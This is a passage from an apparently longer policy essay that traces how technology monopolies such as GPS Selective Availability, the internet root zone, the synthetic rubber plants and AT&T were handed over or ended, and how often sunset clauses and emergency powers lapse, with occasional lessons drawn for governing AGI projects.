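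Clinton announced his own policy on March 29, about a month before the deadline. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) stated an "intention" to end Selective Availability within a decade while giving American forces time to prepare. Starting in 2000, the President would decide each year whether to continue it, with advice from the Secretary of Defense and others. The policy also created a board to manage GPS, chaired jointly by the Defense and Transportation Departments.

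Unlike the Baruch Plan, the 1996 policy set a date, but its terms were otherwise just as one-sided. Foreign governments could not invoke the promise, and the United States alone would judge whether it was ready. The yearly decision was useful because, from 2000, the President would have to choose to keep the error rather than leave it in place by default. The US GPS Industry Council, which represented manufacturers, welcomed the policy and told FlightGlobal that foreign customers "can now make confident investment decisions".

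### The switch-off

In December 1998 Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the military's joint staff to work out how to end Selective Availability. The staff spent 14 months on the question and recommended in February 2000 that he go ahead. Clinton approved the change on Friday, April 28, and announced it on Monday, May 1. The State Department had informally told allies about the plan, which Money described as more of a notification than a consultation.

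| Measure of horizontal accuracy | With the deliberate error | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Official prediction for civilian users | Within 100 metres | Within 20 metres |
| Radius containing 95% of readings at Erlanger, Kentucky | 45.0 metres | 6.3 metres |

The prediction comes from the government's *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*, and the measurements from *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, which compares readings from May 1 and May 3. The Kentucky figures are from a single station that used two frequencies to cancel errors from the upper atmosphere, which most civilian receivers of the time could not do. Monitoring stations from Antarctica to Norway all recorded the deliberate error disappearing within a minute or two, shortly after midnight in Washington.

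Money called the change "essentially a software fix". A single operator had improved the service worldwide with one set of commands, and could have degraded it again just as quickly. When a reporter asked whether the government could change its mind about a region the next morning, Money replied that it would deny the signal only in a conflict, to protect American or coalition forces. The decision would go up through the Pentagon to the White House.

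### Why the military agreed

According to the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), the Pentagon had waited to stop degrading the civilian signal only until it could deny GPS to an enemy in one region while everyone else kept using it. The final test that convinced Money took place just before the February report. He refused to describe the method but said the military could, for example, deny the signal in the Balkans without people in Berlin or Athens noticing. Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) added that threat assessments had predicted minimal effects on national security.

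Other people suspected different motives. Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) collected some of the theories then circulating on the internet. Their proposed motives were that Clinton wanted to undercut Galileo, the satellite navigation system the Europeans were planning; that he wanted to divide delegates at an international radio conference opening in Istanbul the next week; and that he wanted to help Vice President Gore's presidential campaign. Money said the conference was not the reason, and Jim Baker, the head of the government's ocean and weather agency, said rival systems were "not really a driver".

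The dates fit the official account better. Clinton promised in 1996 to end Selective Availability, and the joint staff began its work two months before the European Commission proposed Galileo in February 1999. Pace and colleagues had advised the government in 1995 to keep Selective Availability until it had consulted other countries and demonstrated countermeasures, and events followed roughly that order. Galileo or the election may still have affected the choice of May over October, when the Pentagon's recommendation was due.

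The test of regional jamming explains when the military gave up the deliberate error. The military was willing to give it up because differential GPS had already made it much less useful, and keeping it caused diplomatic problems. Lopez reported in the aviation press that a study Congress had ordered from the National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration found that the practice added to foreign doubts about relying on GPS. The study recommended that the Pentagon keep control of the system but lose the power to degrade it.

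Industry lobbying probably mattered less than the size of the market suggests. By 2000 GPS had more than 4 million users and sales of $8 billion, according to the White House fact sheet *President Clinton* (2000). Manufacturers wanted a more accurate signal, but companies that sold corrections profited from its errors. Pace and colleagues found that falling prices drove sales much more than accuracy did, and that companies most feared unpredictable government policy. Clinton's promise, which included a deadline, met much of that concern four years before the signal improved.

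The military itself gained from civilian customers. In 1975 a Pentagon-sponsored study estimated that a military receiver would cost about $25,000. In 1993 the Pentagon bought nearly 14,000 for under $1,600 each, and McLaughlin attributes much of the saving to mass production for civilians. He concluded that the armed forces were the main beneficiaries, though he had begun his research suspecting that manufacturers had stolen GPS from them.

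### What moved and what stayed

| Layer | Before May 2000 | Since May 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | US Air Force | US Air Force, then the US Space Force |
| Ownership | US government owns the satellites and control stations; users own their receivers | The same |
| Access | Free open signal with deliberate error; encrypted signal for American and approved allied forces | Free open signal without it; encrypted signal still restricted |
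| Know-how | Published signal specifications let any company build a receiver | The same |
| Rule-making | The President and the Pentagon, joined by the Transportation Department in the 1990s | The President, advised by several departments |

The United States widened access to GPS and improved the service, but still ran it and could withdraw it, much as a company may open an AI model to the public while keeping its weights. The board that Clinton created in 1996 gave civilian officials more influence over GPS, but those officials belonged to the same government. President Bush replaced Clinton's policy in December 2004 with *U.S. Space-Based Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Policy* (2004), and President Trump replaced Bush's in January 2021. Neither president needed a foreign government's consent.

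Still, withdrawing access can be politically hard even when it is technically easy. Before 2000, some defenders of Selective Availability argued for leaving the error on in peacetime because they expected civilians to grow so dependent on an accurate signal that no president would dare to degrade it again, even in a war. Their fear was reasonable, since on September 17, 2001, six days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the government announced that it had not used Selective Availability since switching it off and that its policy had not changed.

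### Removing the capability from the satellites

In September 2007 Bush accepted a Pentagon recommendation to stop buying satellites that could degrade the civilian signal. The next generation, GPS III, would lack the feature, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007). The government's page *Selective Availability* describes this as making the 2000 policy permanent.

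Removing a capability is a stronger commitment than promising not to use it. A president could have quickly reversed the promise of 2000. Once the fleet consists of satellites without the capability, a president who wanted it back would have to ask Congress for money, order a new design and wait years for enough launches. That delay would give airlines and foreign governments time to notice and prepare, which protects them even if they distrust the president.

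The commitment took effect slowly, however. Bush's decision applied only to future purchases, not to satellites already in orbit, and the first GPS III satellite did not launch until December 2018. Foreign governments also have to rely on the American description of what is inside the satellites. Independent stations around the world continuously measure the signal's accuracy, but an accurate signal is evidence only that nobody is using the feature, not that the satellites lack it.

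The United States also kept other ways to deny accurate GPS to an enemy. Its forces can jam the open signal in a war zone. Its controllers still send the satellites the clock and orbit data that every receiver needs, so in principle they could send false data or switch off the civilian signal, though either would do far more damage than the old deliberate error. A second official page, also called *Selective Availability*, describes regional denial as the replacement for degrading the signal worldwide. A country in a future war zone therefore gained little from the 2007 decision.

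The Pentagon itself recommended the change, when it had not used the feature for seven years and had a better tool available. Removing a capability constrains a government only to the extent that it might later want the capability and has no substitute. In this case, the removal mainly reassured commercial users, who had worried that the error might return. That was worth doing, but it is weak evidence about whether a government would give up a capability it still valued.

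### The systems that other countries built

Pace and colleagues warned in 1995 that the United States could not count on keeping a monopoly over precise satellite navigation, because the technology was relatively simple. The Soviet Union had already built a similar system, GLONASS, which did not degrade its civilian signal. But Russia struggled to pay for replacement satellites, and GLONASS did not become a serious alternative until Russia restored the full set of satellites in 2011.

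Better accuracy did not persuade Europe to drop Galileo. European transport ministers approved it in March 2002, less than two years after the United States switched off the deliberate error in GPS, and it began service under civilian control in December 2016. RAND's study had found that foreign users worried more about the Pentagon's control of GPS than about the error, which is a likely reason. If Clinton had hoped to stop Galileo by improving the signal, he had left the larger worry in place.

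China launched its first BeiDou navigation satellites in late 2000 and completed a worldwide system in 2020. India built a regional system, and Japan built one that mainly improves GPS over its own territory. China and India wanted navigation for their armed forces that the United States could not switch off, and a better civilian GPS signal would not have given them that.

Rival satellite systems limit what the United States could gain by degrading GPS again. Many phones now receive signals from several systems, so a deliberate worldwide error in GPS would do less harm to an enemy and would push more customers toward the rivals. This protection has lasted through several changes of president and does not depend on the equipment on American satellites.

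Galileo does less to limit American control in a war zone. The Pentagon objected to Galileo partly because one of its planned signals overlapped the new American military code, which would have made it hard to jam one without the other. In 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed to separate the signals, so American forces could jam Galileo's open service locally while still using their own military signal.

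## Other monopolies that were handed over, wound up, sold or broken up

The bomb, Intelsat and GPS are the famous cases, so a wider set is a useful check. Each case below meets three conditions: one holder controlled the technology or its most important part, the government thought the technology mattered to national strength, and documents show how that control ended or how someone tried to end it.

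This rule leaves out monopolies that nobody tried to end, so it can't show how often holders give up control. All seven cases it produced are American, partly because American agencies and courts publish so much of their paperwork. The cases add a private holder and several new technologies, but no other country.

### The internet's names and numbers

A computer that looks up an internet name starts from the root zone, a short file listing every top-level domain (.com, .org, .uk and so on) and the servers that hold each one's details. Everyone has to use the same file, or one name could lead to different places. Somebody also has to give out the numbers that identify computers and keep lists of technical codes. Jon Postel took on this record-keeping as a graduate student in Los Angeles, under contracts with the Defense Department. The work became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority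 (IANA), a name for "a function more than an entity", according to *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998) by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). NTIA is the Commerce Department agency that advises the President on communications.

By the early 2000s, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit body in California, checked each request to change the root zone. NTIA then authorised the change, and the American company Verisign edited the file and distributed it. If Brazil wanted to move .br to new machines, an American official had to approve.

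The United States is not known to have refused a country's request for political reasons, but foreign governments disliked depending on its restraint. In principle, a US official could have removed a country's domain from the root zone. Organisations in several countries ran copies of the root zone and might have ignored such a change, which could have split the internet into rival versions.

President Clinton told the Commerce Department in July 1997 to privatize the internet's domain name system. NTIA's draft plan of January 1998 would have phased out government oversight "in no event later than September 30, 2000". The final statement in June kept that as the "outside" date, but only "to the extent that the new corporation is established and operationally stable". The government alone would judge stability, and the statement had no force of law. Many commenters on the draft had asked for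 a faster schedule.

NTIA also ruled out management by governments or intergovernmental organisations, although a few commenters had proposed the United Nations or the International Telecommunication Union. The new corporation would have its headquarters in the United States, where much of the expertise was.

Organisers set up ICANN that autumn, and in November the Commerce Department signed an agreement with it that ran to September 30, 2000. The department extended the agreement four times, to 2006, then replaced it with one that ran to 2009. It also gave ICANN a separate contract for the IANA work, which it kept renewing. Some of the delay was justified, because ICANN was slow to reach terms with the operators of national domains and its members argued over how to choose its directors.

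In June 2005 the Bush administration dropped the goal and announced that the United States would keep its role in authorising changes to the root zone, with no end date. Brazil, China and Iran were among the countries pressing for governments to share control before a UN summit that November. In August, after thousands of complaints, a Commerce Department official asked ICANN to delay a planned .xxx domain for pornography. ICANN put off its decision, rejected the domain in 2007 and approved it in 2011. Other governments had also objected, so the American request may not have been decisive, but it showed that the department could try to influence ICANN without using its power over the root zone.

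The US Commerce Department gave up part of its role in 2009, when it let its oversight agreement with ICANN lapse and international panels took over the reviews. It kept the IANA contract and the power to approve root zone changes.

### The 2014 conditions and the fight over the handover

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, disclosed the scale of American surveillance. In October the heads of ICANN and other technical bodies met in Montevideo and called for faster globalization of the IANA functions. On March 14, 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role. It attributed the timing to ICANN's greater maturity and growing international support for its style of governance, and pointed out that the American role was always supposed to be temporary. The disclosures probably mattered too, because they made American stewardship much harder to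 defend abroad.

NTIA asked ICANN to organise a proposal that had broad support and met four conditions:

- It would support the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments all take part.
- It would keep the domain name system secure and stable.
- It would meet the needs of the organisations that used IANA's services.
- It would keep the internet open.

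NTIA added that it would not accept a government-led or intergovernmental successor. Congress had passed resolutions supporting the multistakeholder model, and ICANN (2014) collected reactions from lawmakers, one of which was that the contract must never pass to a government. The restriction made the handover easier to defend in Washington and kept the governments that had complained most loudly from taking over the role.

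Outsiders mostly welcomed the plan to transfer the IANA functions. Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, said that one government's special role had caused concern for more than a decade, even though the United States had not been very "hands-on". CircleID's *NTIA's Intention to Transfer IANA Functions to the Global Community* (2014) called the plan welcome but "a tall order".

The negotiations took two years, largely because participants saw that removing NTIA would also remove a check on ICANN. They made new safeguards a condition of the transfer. Under the final plan, groups representing ICANN's participants can reject its budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove its directors. ICANN moved the IANA work into an affiliate under contracts with the main users of that work. The regional bodies that distribute internet numbers and the engineers who write internet standards can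 each end their contract and hire someone else. ICANN therefore has to keep its customers' consent, which the Commerce Department never had to do.

The IANA contract was due to expire on September 30, 2015, but the plan was not ready, so NTIA extended the contract for a year. Opponents in Congress had already passed spending laws that barred NTIA from using its budget to give up the role. In September 2016 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to add another ban to a stopgap spending bill. He argued that the handover would help authoritarian governments censor the internet, and Donald Trump's presidential campaign backed him. Congressional leaders passed the bill without the ban.

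Some opponents also argued that the root zone was government property, which only Congress may give away. The GAO concluded that the transfer probably involved no government property. The attorneys general of Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued anyway, and on September 30 a federal judge in Texas refused to stop the handover. The contract lapsed at midnight, exactly sixteen years after the original deadline.

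Supporters of the handover had an advantage because NTIA only had to let a contract run out, while opponents needed a new law or a court order within weeks. In the 2000s, expiring contracts had not ended the Commerce Department's role, because the department wanted to stay and could sign an extension whenever a contract came up for renewal.

The handover counts as giving up the power to approve changes, which the United States can't recover by administrative order. In 2018, under President Trump, NTIA asked the public whether and how to "unwind" the transition, but it was not reversed. However, ICANN is still a California corporation, so American courts and sanctions apply to it, and Congress could pass laws that bind it. The Commerce Department also kept a separate agreement with Verisign that covers the price of .com names.

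The United States gave up a power that it hardly used and that would have damaged the internet if used aggressively, so the case is weaker evidence about a valuable monopoly. Even so, the handover came sixteen years later than promised. An AGI project that promised to hand over "once a successor is stable" would have the same freedom to decide that the successor is not ready.

### The synthetic rubber plants

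Early in 1942 Japan's conquests in Southeast Asia cut off about nine tenths of the American supply of natural rubber. The government paid for a new synthetic rubber industry and hired rubber, oil and chemical companies to run it. After the war it still owned nearly all the plants that made GR-S, the general-purpose tire rubber made from butadiene and styrene. It also owned the plants for butyl, a rubber suited to inner tubes.

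The U.S. Senate's *Synthetic Rubber* (1958), a study by the economist Robert Solo, reports that plans to sell the plants date back to 1946. An interagency committee proposed selling the efficient ones only if the sale would create a strong and diversified private industry. Some plants were sold, including four of the five that made styrene, but there was too little demand for the rest. In January 1950 Truman sent Congress a more detailed plan that would have limited how much capacity one company could buy and set in advance the royalties patent owners could charge.

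The Korean War stopped that plan. Truman recalled in a message held by the Truman Library (1952) that he had signed an extension of the Rubber Act, the law behind the program, one day before the war began. Congress moved the law's end date again in 1952 and 1953, according to the U.S. Code (2011), and the law expired on May 1, 1955.

The 1953 disposal act set out a procedure, which the U.S. Code's *Disposal of Government-Owned Rubber-Producing Facilities* (2014) preserves:

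1. A commission of three people advertises the plants and accepts offers for at least six months.
2. It negotiates with the bidders for at least seven months.
3. The Attorney General has up to 90 days to advise whether the proposed sales would break antitrust law.
4. The commission reports to Congress by January 31, 1955.
5. Either the House or the Senate may reject a sale within 60 days. If neither does, the contract takes effect.
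6. The government transfers the plants within another 60 days, and the commission closes 30 days later.

The sales could go ahead unless Congress blocked them. Officials had to shut down any unsold plants and hold them in reserve, and the government could not make rubber in them again without a new act of Congress.

Congress added other safeguards. The sales had to include enough plants to make 500,000 long tons of general-purpose rubber and 43,000 of butyl a year. Buyers had to accept a national security clause that kept the plants, or equivalent ones, available for ten years. Commission members and their senior negotiators could not work for a buyer for two years afterwards, and anyone who did faced up to a year in prison.

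The commission advertised the plants in November 1953, had offers from 35 bidders by the following May, and reported on January 24, 1955, a week before the deadline. The plants it proposed to sell could make 689,600 tons of general-purpose rubber and 90,000 tons of butyl. Some members of the House tried to block one sale, to Shell, but the House Committee on Armed Services recommended against their resolution in *Disapproving proposed sale to Shell Oil Co. of certain synthetic rubber facilities*, and the sale went ahead. Congress passed three more laws in 1955 and 1956 to deal with plants in Texas, West Virginia and Kentucky, and each briefly extended the commission's term.

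### Why the operators became the owners

The government got out of the rubber business roughly on schedule, but it had much less success in creating competition. Each plant that combined butadiene and styrene into rubber, except one in Los Angeles, drew a single bid, from the company that had been running it. Only Standard Oil and its affiliates bid for the butyl plants. The eight butadiene plants attracted 15 bidders, but all except one went to the previous operator or a company connected with it.

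The commission's explanation was that the operators had the experience and the money, and that many plants depended on a neighbouring refinery. Solo thought this was incomplete because it did not explain why the operators, who had plenty of experience, never bid for each other's rubber plants. He could not rule out an understanding among them, but he gave no direct evidence of one.

He put more weight on patents. For a decade the government had let contractors build their own patented processes into plants it owned. When the commission asked which rights the companies would assert against a new owner, Standard Oil of New Jersey listed 163 patents on butyl rubber alone. Phillips Petroleum said it would charge a royalty to any private owner that kept running a plant it had designed. The commission sent these claims to bidders without saying which were valid, and an outsider could hardly calculate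 what a plant was worth.

The national security clause was weak too. A buyer had 180 days to restart production after the government asked, and could have an indefinite extension if it could not get labour or materials. As the U.S. Senate study points out, both would be scarce in a war. The commission relied instead on growing commercial demand for synthetic rubber to keep the plants running, which Solo conceded was probably right.

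Canada instead put its wartime plant in a state-owned company, Polymer Corporation, which replaced its private contractors with its own staff by 1951 and made a profit. Solo argued that the United States could have done the same with some of its plants and sold shares gradually, so that buyers would not have needed their own technical knowledge.

The sale did end the government's ownership. But the government had never held much of the know-how, so only the companies that did could easily use what it sold. Forethought's plan for AGI also relies on private contractors. If those contractors ended up with the researchers, the working methods and the patents, a later sale of the project might have only one serious bidder.

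### The wartime science office

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) fits the selection rule least well, because the Army and Navy also had their own laboratories. But from 1941 it directed most of the civilian research on American weapons and military medicine, including radar and penicillin, and it managed work on the atomic bomb until the Army took over. Under its director, Vannevar Bush, it spent about half a billion dollars, mainly through contracts with universities and companies.

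Bush began to plan the office's closure in 1944. He thought that an agency built on emergency powers should not continue into peacetime, and he expected the university scientists to leave as soon as they could. In July 1945 he proposed that Congress create a permanent civilian foundation to pay for research. The radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had employed nearly 4,000 people, closed at the end of that year. Truman abolished what remained of OSRD on December 31, 1947.

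Much of this moved to other parts of the government. Medical contracts went to the Public Health Service, and weapons research went to the armed forces. But outsiders gained know-how, because the radar scientists published their work in 28 volumes that any engineer could buy.

Closing OSRD was easier because Bush had little to lose. The agency made no profit, its staff were leaving, and he had another job as president of the Carnegie Institution, a private research organisation. He did not get the successor agency he wanted. Truman vetoed a bill for the research foundation in 1947 because its director would not have answered to the President, and Congress did not create the National Science Foundation until 1950. By then the military was the main source of federal money for university physics, so Bush, who had closed OSRD on principle, had left much of its field to the armed forces.

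### The Bell System's patents

AT&T, through its Bell System companies, ran most American telephones and made its own equipment. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, arguing that AT&T shut out other manufacturers by buying almost everything from its own subsidiary.

The Defense Department opposed breaking up AT&T. Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, built missile systems, and Western Electric managed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory for the Atomic Energy Commission. This strategic value protected AT&T. In January 1956 the Justice Department settled for a consent decree, an agreement that a court enforces. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents, nearly 8,000, to American companies without royalties. The decree also barred AT&T from most businesses other than regulated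 telephone service and government work.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared citations of Bell's patents with citations of closely matched patents from other owners. They estimate that the decree increased citations by other companies by 17% in the first five years, or about 1,000 in total, mostly from young and small companies. VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, a summary of the research, gives a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's dollars.

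The increase came entirely from outside the telephone equipment industry. A company that wanted to make switchboards could now use Bell's inventions for free, but the main customer was still AT&T, which bought from Western Electric. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that free licences alone did not open a market that Bell had closed to competitors.

The 17% may not be due to the patents alone, since the decree also kept Bell out of other industries. A young electronics company gained the right to use Bell's inventions and some assurance that Bell would not compete with it. An order to publish an AGI project's know-how might likewise help others a lot in fields the project stayed out of, and much less where it remained the main buyer or seller.

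The transfer was also hard to reverse. AT&T could not withdraw licences that a court had ordered, and competitors could keep what they had learned even after the patents expired. That know-how did become outdated, though, and Bell could charge reasonable royalties for patents it obtained after the decree.

### The 1984 breakup

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, this time over its treatment of competitors in long-distance service as well as equipment. In 1981, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted the government to drop the case because the military depended on a single national network. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, refused. By then the trial had begun, and the judge had indicated that the government's evidence was strong.

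AT&T settled in January 1982 by agreeing to give up its 22 local telephone companies. The judge approved the decree that August after requiring changes. AT&T had eighteen months to complete the separation and finished on January 1, 1984, about seven weeks early. The local companies became seven independent regional firms. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and was freed from the 1956 limits on what other businesses it could enter.

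The AT&T breakup was forced, even though the company signed the agreement, because it was trying to avoid a worse judgment. Competition in long-distance service grew quickly, but each regional firm kept a near-monopoly over local calls in its own territory. Mergers later undid much of the division. One of the seven regional firms, by then called SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

The government could break up AT&T because a court had authority over the company, which had no army or vote in Congress. Even so, the case took more than nine years from lawsuit to breakup, and the Defense Department argued for AT&T during both attempts to break it up. A corporate AGI project on which the military relied could expect similar help, and a nine-year case might be far too slow.

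### Landsat and cryptography

The privatization of Landsat failed for lack of customers. NASA launched the first of these land-imaging satellites in 1972, and Congress passed a law to privatize the program in 1984. In 1985 the Commerce Department gave EOSAT, a joint venture of two aerospace and electronics companies, the right to run the satellites and sell their pictures. EOSAT charged up to $4,400 per scene, many researchers stopped buying, and sales never came close to paying for new satellites. In 1989 money was so short that the government prepared to switch the satellites off. The armed forces then used Landsat pictures in the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1992 Congress repealed the privatization law and returned the program to government management. Taking the system back was fairly easy because the government still owned the satellites and had kept paying for them.

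The US government lost its monopoly on strong cryptography to outside inventors. After the Second World War, the NSA and its allies knew far more about codes than anyone else and kept nearly all of it secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology soon devised a practical system for encrypting messages. British government mathematicians had discovered the same ideas a few years earlier, but the public did not learn of this until 1997. American officials tried to slow the spread of encryption through secrecy orders and export controls, and in 1993 they proposed a chip that would let the government hold a copy of every key, but few people wanted it. When the government relaxed most of its limits on exporting encryption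 software in January 2000, the limits no longer contained the knowledge, because anyone with an internet connection could already download the software.

### Promises and dates

The IANA and rubber cases differ mostly in who could change the deadline. The Commerce Department could extend its own role by signing a contract, and it did so for sixteen years. Congress had put off selling the rubber plants several times, but after 1953 the officials who ran them could not extend the program themselves. AT&T met its deadline because a judge was supervising it. It is hard to tell how much the dates alone mattered, because there are few cases and the holders with fixed deadlines were also the ones that somebody had the authority to command.

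| Holder | Layers that moved | Who compelled it | Promised date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department (internet names and numbers) | Approval of root zone changes and the remaining oversight of IANA | Nobody; foreign governments and engineers applied pressure | September 30, 2000, if the new body was stable | October 1, 2016 |
| US government (synthetic rubber) | Ownership; companies already had operation and most know-how | Congress | Spring 1955, unless Congress objected | Mostly 1955, with the last plants left for later laws |
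| OSRD (wartime research) | Contracts to other agencies; radar know-how to the public | Nobody; its director planned the closure | After the war, with no fixed date | December 31, 1947 |
| AT&T (patents) | Know-how | Justice Department, through a court decree | None before the decree | January 24, 1956 |
| AT&T (local telephone service) | Operation and ownership | Justice Department and a federal court | February 1984 | January 1, 1984 |
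| US government (Landsat) | Operation and sale of pictures, later taken back | Congress, in both directions | No fixed date for full privatization | 1985; reversed by law in 1992 |
| US government (strong cryptography) | Know-how, then most control over exports | Outside inventors | None | From 1976; most export limits relaxed in 2000 |

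## How often time limits on public power take effect

Nobody appears to have counted how often technology monopolies end on time, as the rubber plants roughly did and the Commerce Department's internet role did not. But researchers and government offices have counted what happens when agencies and legal powers reach a set end date. The outcome depends heavily on who has to act for the power to continue.

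### Texas and its agencies

In 1976, Colorado passed the first American law giving state agencies automatic end dates. Another 35 states followed within a few years, though about a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws. Texas began in 1977 and has kept a running tally.

A Texas agency ends on a fixed date unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. Before that date, the Sunset Advisory Commission, made up of ten legislators and two members of the public, studies whether the state still needs the agency. The commission holds hearings and recommends keeping, changing, merging or abolishing the agency. An abolished agency can take up to a year to close.

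Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) gives totals since 1977 for the first three rows below. The last row is the remainder.

| Outcome | Agencies and programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 603 | 100% |
| Abolished outright | 42 | 7% |
| Merged, or abolished with their work moved elsewhere | 54 | 9% |
| Continued | 507 | 84% |

The total of 603 probably counts many agencies more than once. Texas has 134 bodies on its current schedule, and an agency reviewed every 12 years would have come up about four times since 1977. The 7% is therefore closer to an agency's risk of abolition at a single review than over its whole existence. An agency that faced that risk four times would have about a 25% chance of being abolished.

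Abolition has also become rarer. Mulverhill (2017), in *The Texas Sunset Review Process*, an article for the state comptroller, counted 38 abolitions in the first 40 years. Only four followed in the next eight years, perhaps because the early reviews had already removed the easiest targets.

An agency can also disappear while its powers survive. In 2025 legislators did not pass a bill to continue the Texas Lottery Commission, so it expired that September. A separate law moved the lottery and the regulation of charitable bingo to the state's licensing department, so this counts as a change of holder. The lottery now has an end date in 2029.

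Legislators sometimes let an agency's deadline pass without meaning to close the agency. doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Sunset Advisory Commission* records that the legislature adjourned in 2009 without continuing several agencies, including the Department of Transportation. The governor called a special session, and legislators extended the agencies.

A deadline that rarely closes an agency can still change it a good deal, because the need to pass a bill gives legislators a regular chance to revise how the agency works. Since 2001 they have adopted 80% of the Commission's recommended changes to the law. The bills also give lobbyists an opening. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests have used these "must pass" bills to enlarge government.

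### Agencies without an end date

Political scientists have reached very different estimates of how long ordinary federal agencies last. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman listed 175 organisations that existed inside federal departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them (85%) were still operating in 1973. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62% of federal agencies created from 1946 to 1997 had ended.

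Much of the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's rates comes from how they chose their samples. Kaufman compared two lists fifty years apart, so an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears on neither. His 1923 list also favoured organisations that had already survived their first years. Lewis tracked agencies from their creation, so he could count those that closed early. Both had to decide whether a merged or renamed agency had ended, and that choice affects the rate.

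The cases in the previous sections have a similar problem to Kaufman's list, because historians remember the monopolies that lasted long enough to matter. A fair count would have to follow each monopoly from its start.

### National emergencies

An American president who declares a national emergency gains access to powers scattered across many statutes. In 1973 a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress ended all four in the National Emergencies Act of 1976 and, as Little recounts on the History Channel's website, required presidents to renew any new emergency every year.

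An emergency declared by the president ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). Congress may end an emergency earlier but does not have to approve a renewal.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, built a list of these emergencies during a research project that finished in 2018 and has updated it since. Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) has 91 entries up to June 2026. Sorting them by outcome gives these totals:

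| Outcome by June 24, 2026 | All emergencies | Those declared more than ten years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 47 | 24 |
| Ended by a president | 32 | 29 |
| Ended by Congress | 1 | 0 |
| Lapsed without renewal | 5 | 3 |
| Unclear from the list | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 91 | 56 |

Forty-three percent of the emergencies old enough to have come up for renewal at least ten times were still in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property. Presidents ended most of the others deliberately. Congress ended only one emergency, the one for COVID-19, in 2023.

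The five lapses are weak evidence that the yearly deadline constrains presidents. One of the lapsed emergencies concerned sanctions on Iran that the government had already lifted. Another protected Russian property that a newer emergency already covered, and a third dealt with the 2009 swine flu pandemic. President Biden had suspended the order behind the fourth, on electrical equipment, and he let the fifth, on critical minerals, run out after inheriting it from President Trump. None of the lapses clearly took away a power that the sitting president was trying to keep.

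An emergency may continue even after the government misses the deadline to renew it. President Obama renewed an emergency concerning Iranian oil early, in January 2017, and the next notice did not appear until March 2018, so the emergency technically lapsed for two months. The Trump administration then continued it, and the Brennan Center still lists it as in force.

Some of the endings are also misleading, because a new emergency replaced the old one. President Clinton declared an emergency over weapons proliferation in 1993, replaced it with another in September 1994 and replaced that one in November. The list records two endings, but the third emergency is still in force.

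Most emergency declarations support economic sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not use the Act, and says that each responded to a sudden event. Sanctions are supposed to last until a foreign government changes its conduct, so long emergencies are less surprising there than after a hurricane. The count is good evidence that a holder who can renew his own power will usually do so while he has a use for it, but weaker evidence that presidents cling to every power they get.

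### Surveillance powers and Section 702

Congress has set end dates for several surveillance powers and decides itself whether to renew them. Three provisions of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11, 2001, attacks, lapsed in June 2015. Congress restored them a day or so later and ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The three provisions lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not restore them in the following years, though agents could still use them in investigations already under way.

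A larger power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, expired in 2026. It lets intelligence agencies make American communications companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Some of those foreigners write to Americans, and the FBI can search the collected messages for a particular American without asking a judge. Congress enacted the section in 2008 and had extended it before every earlier deadline.

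In April the House blocked a five-year renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and then an 18-month one before settling for a ten-day extension, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*. On April 29 it passed a renewal to 2029 by 235 to 191, but on June 5 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the bill, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

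The House then rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218. Locke Step explains in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, that Democrats refused any extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence. Nineteen Republicans voted no because the bill did not require warrants. Section 702 expired on June 12, partly because of a dispute over an appointment unrelated to the law.

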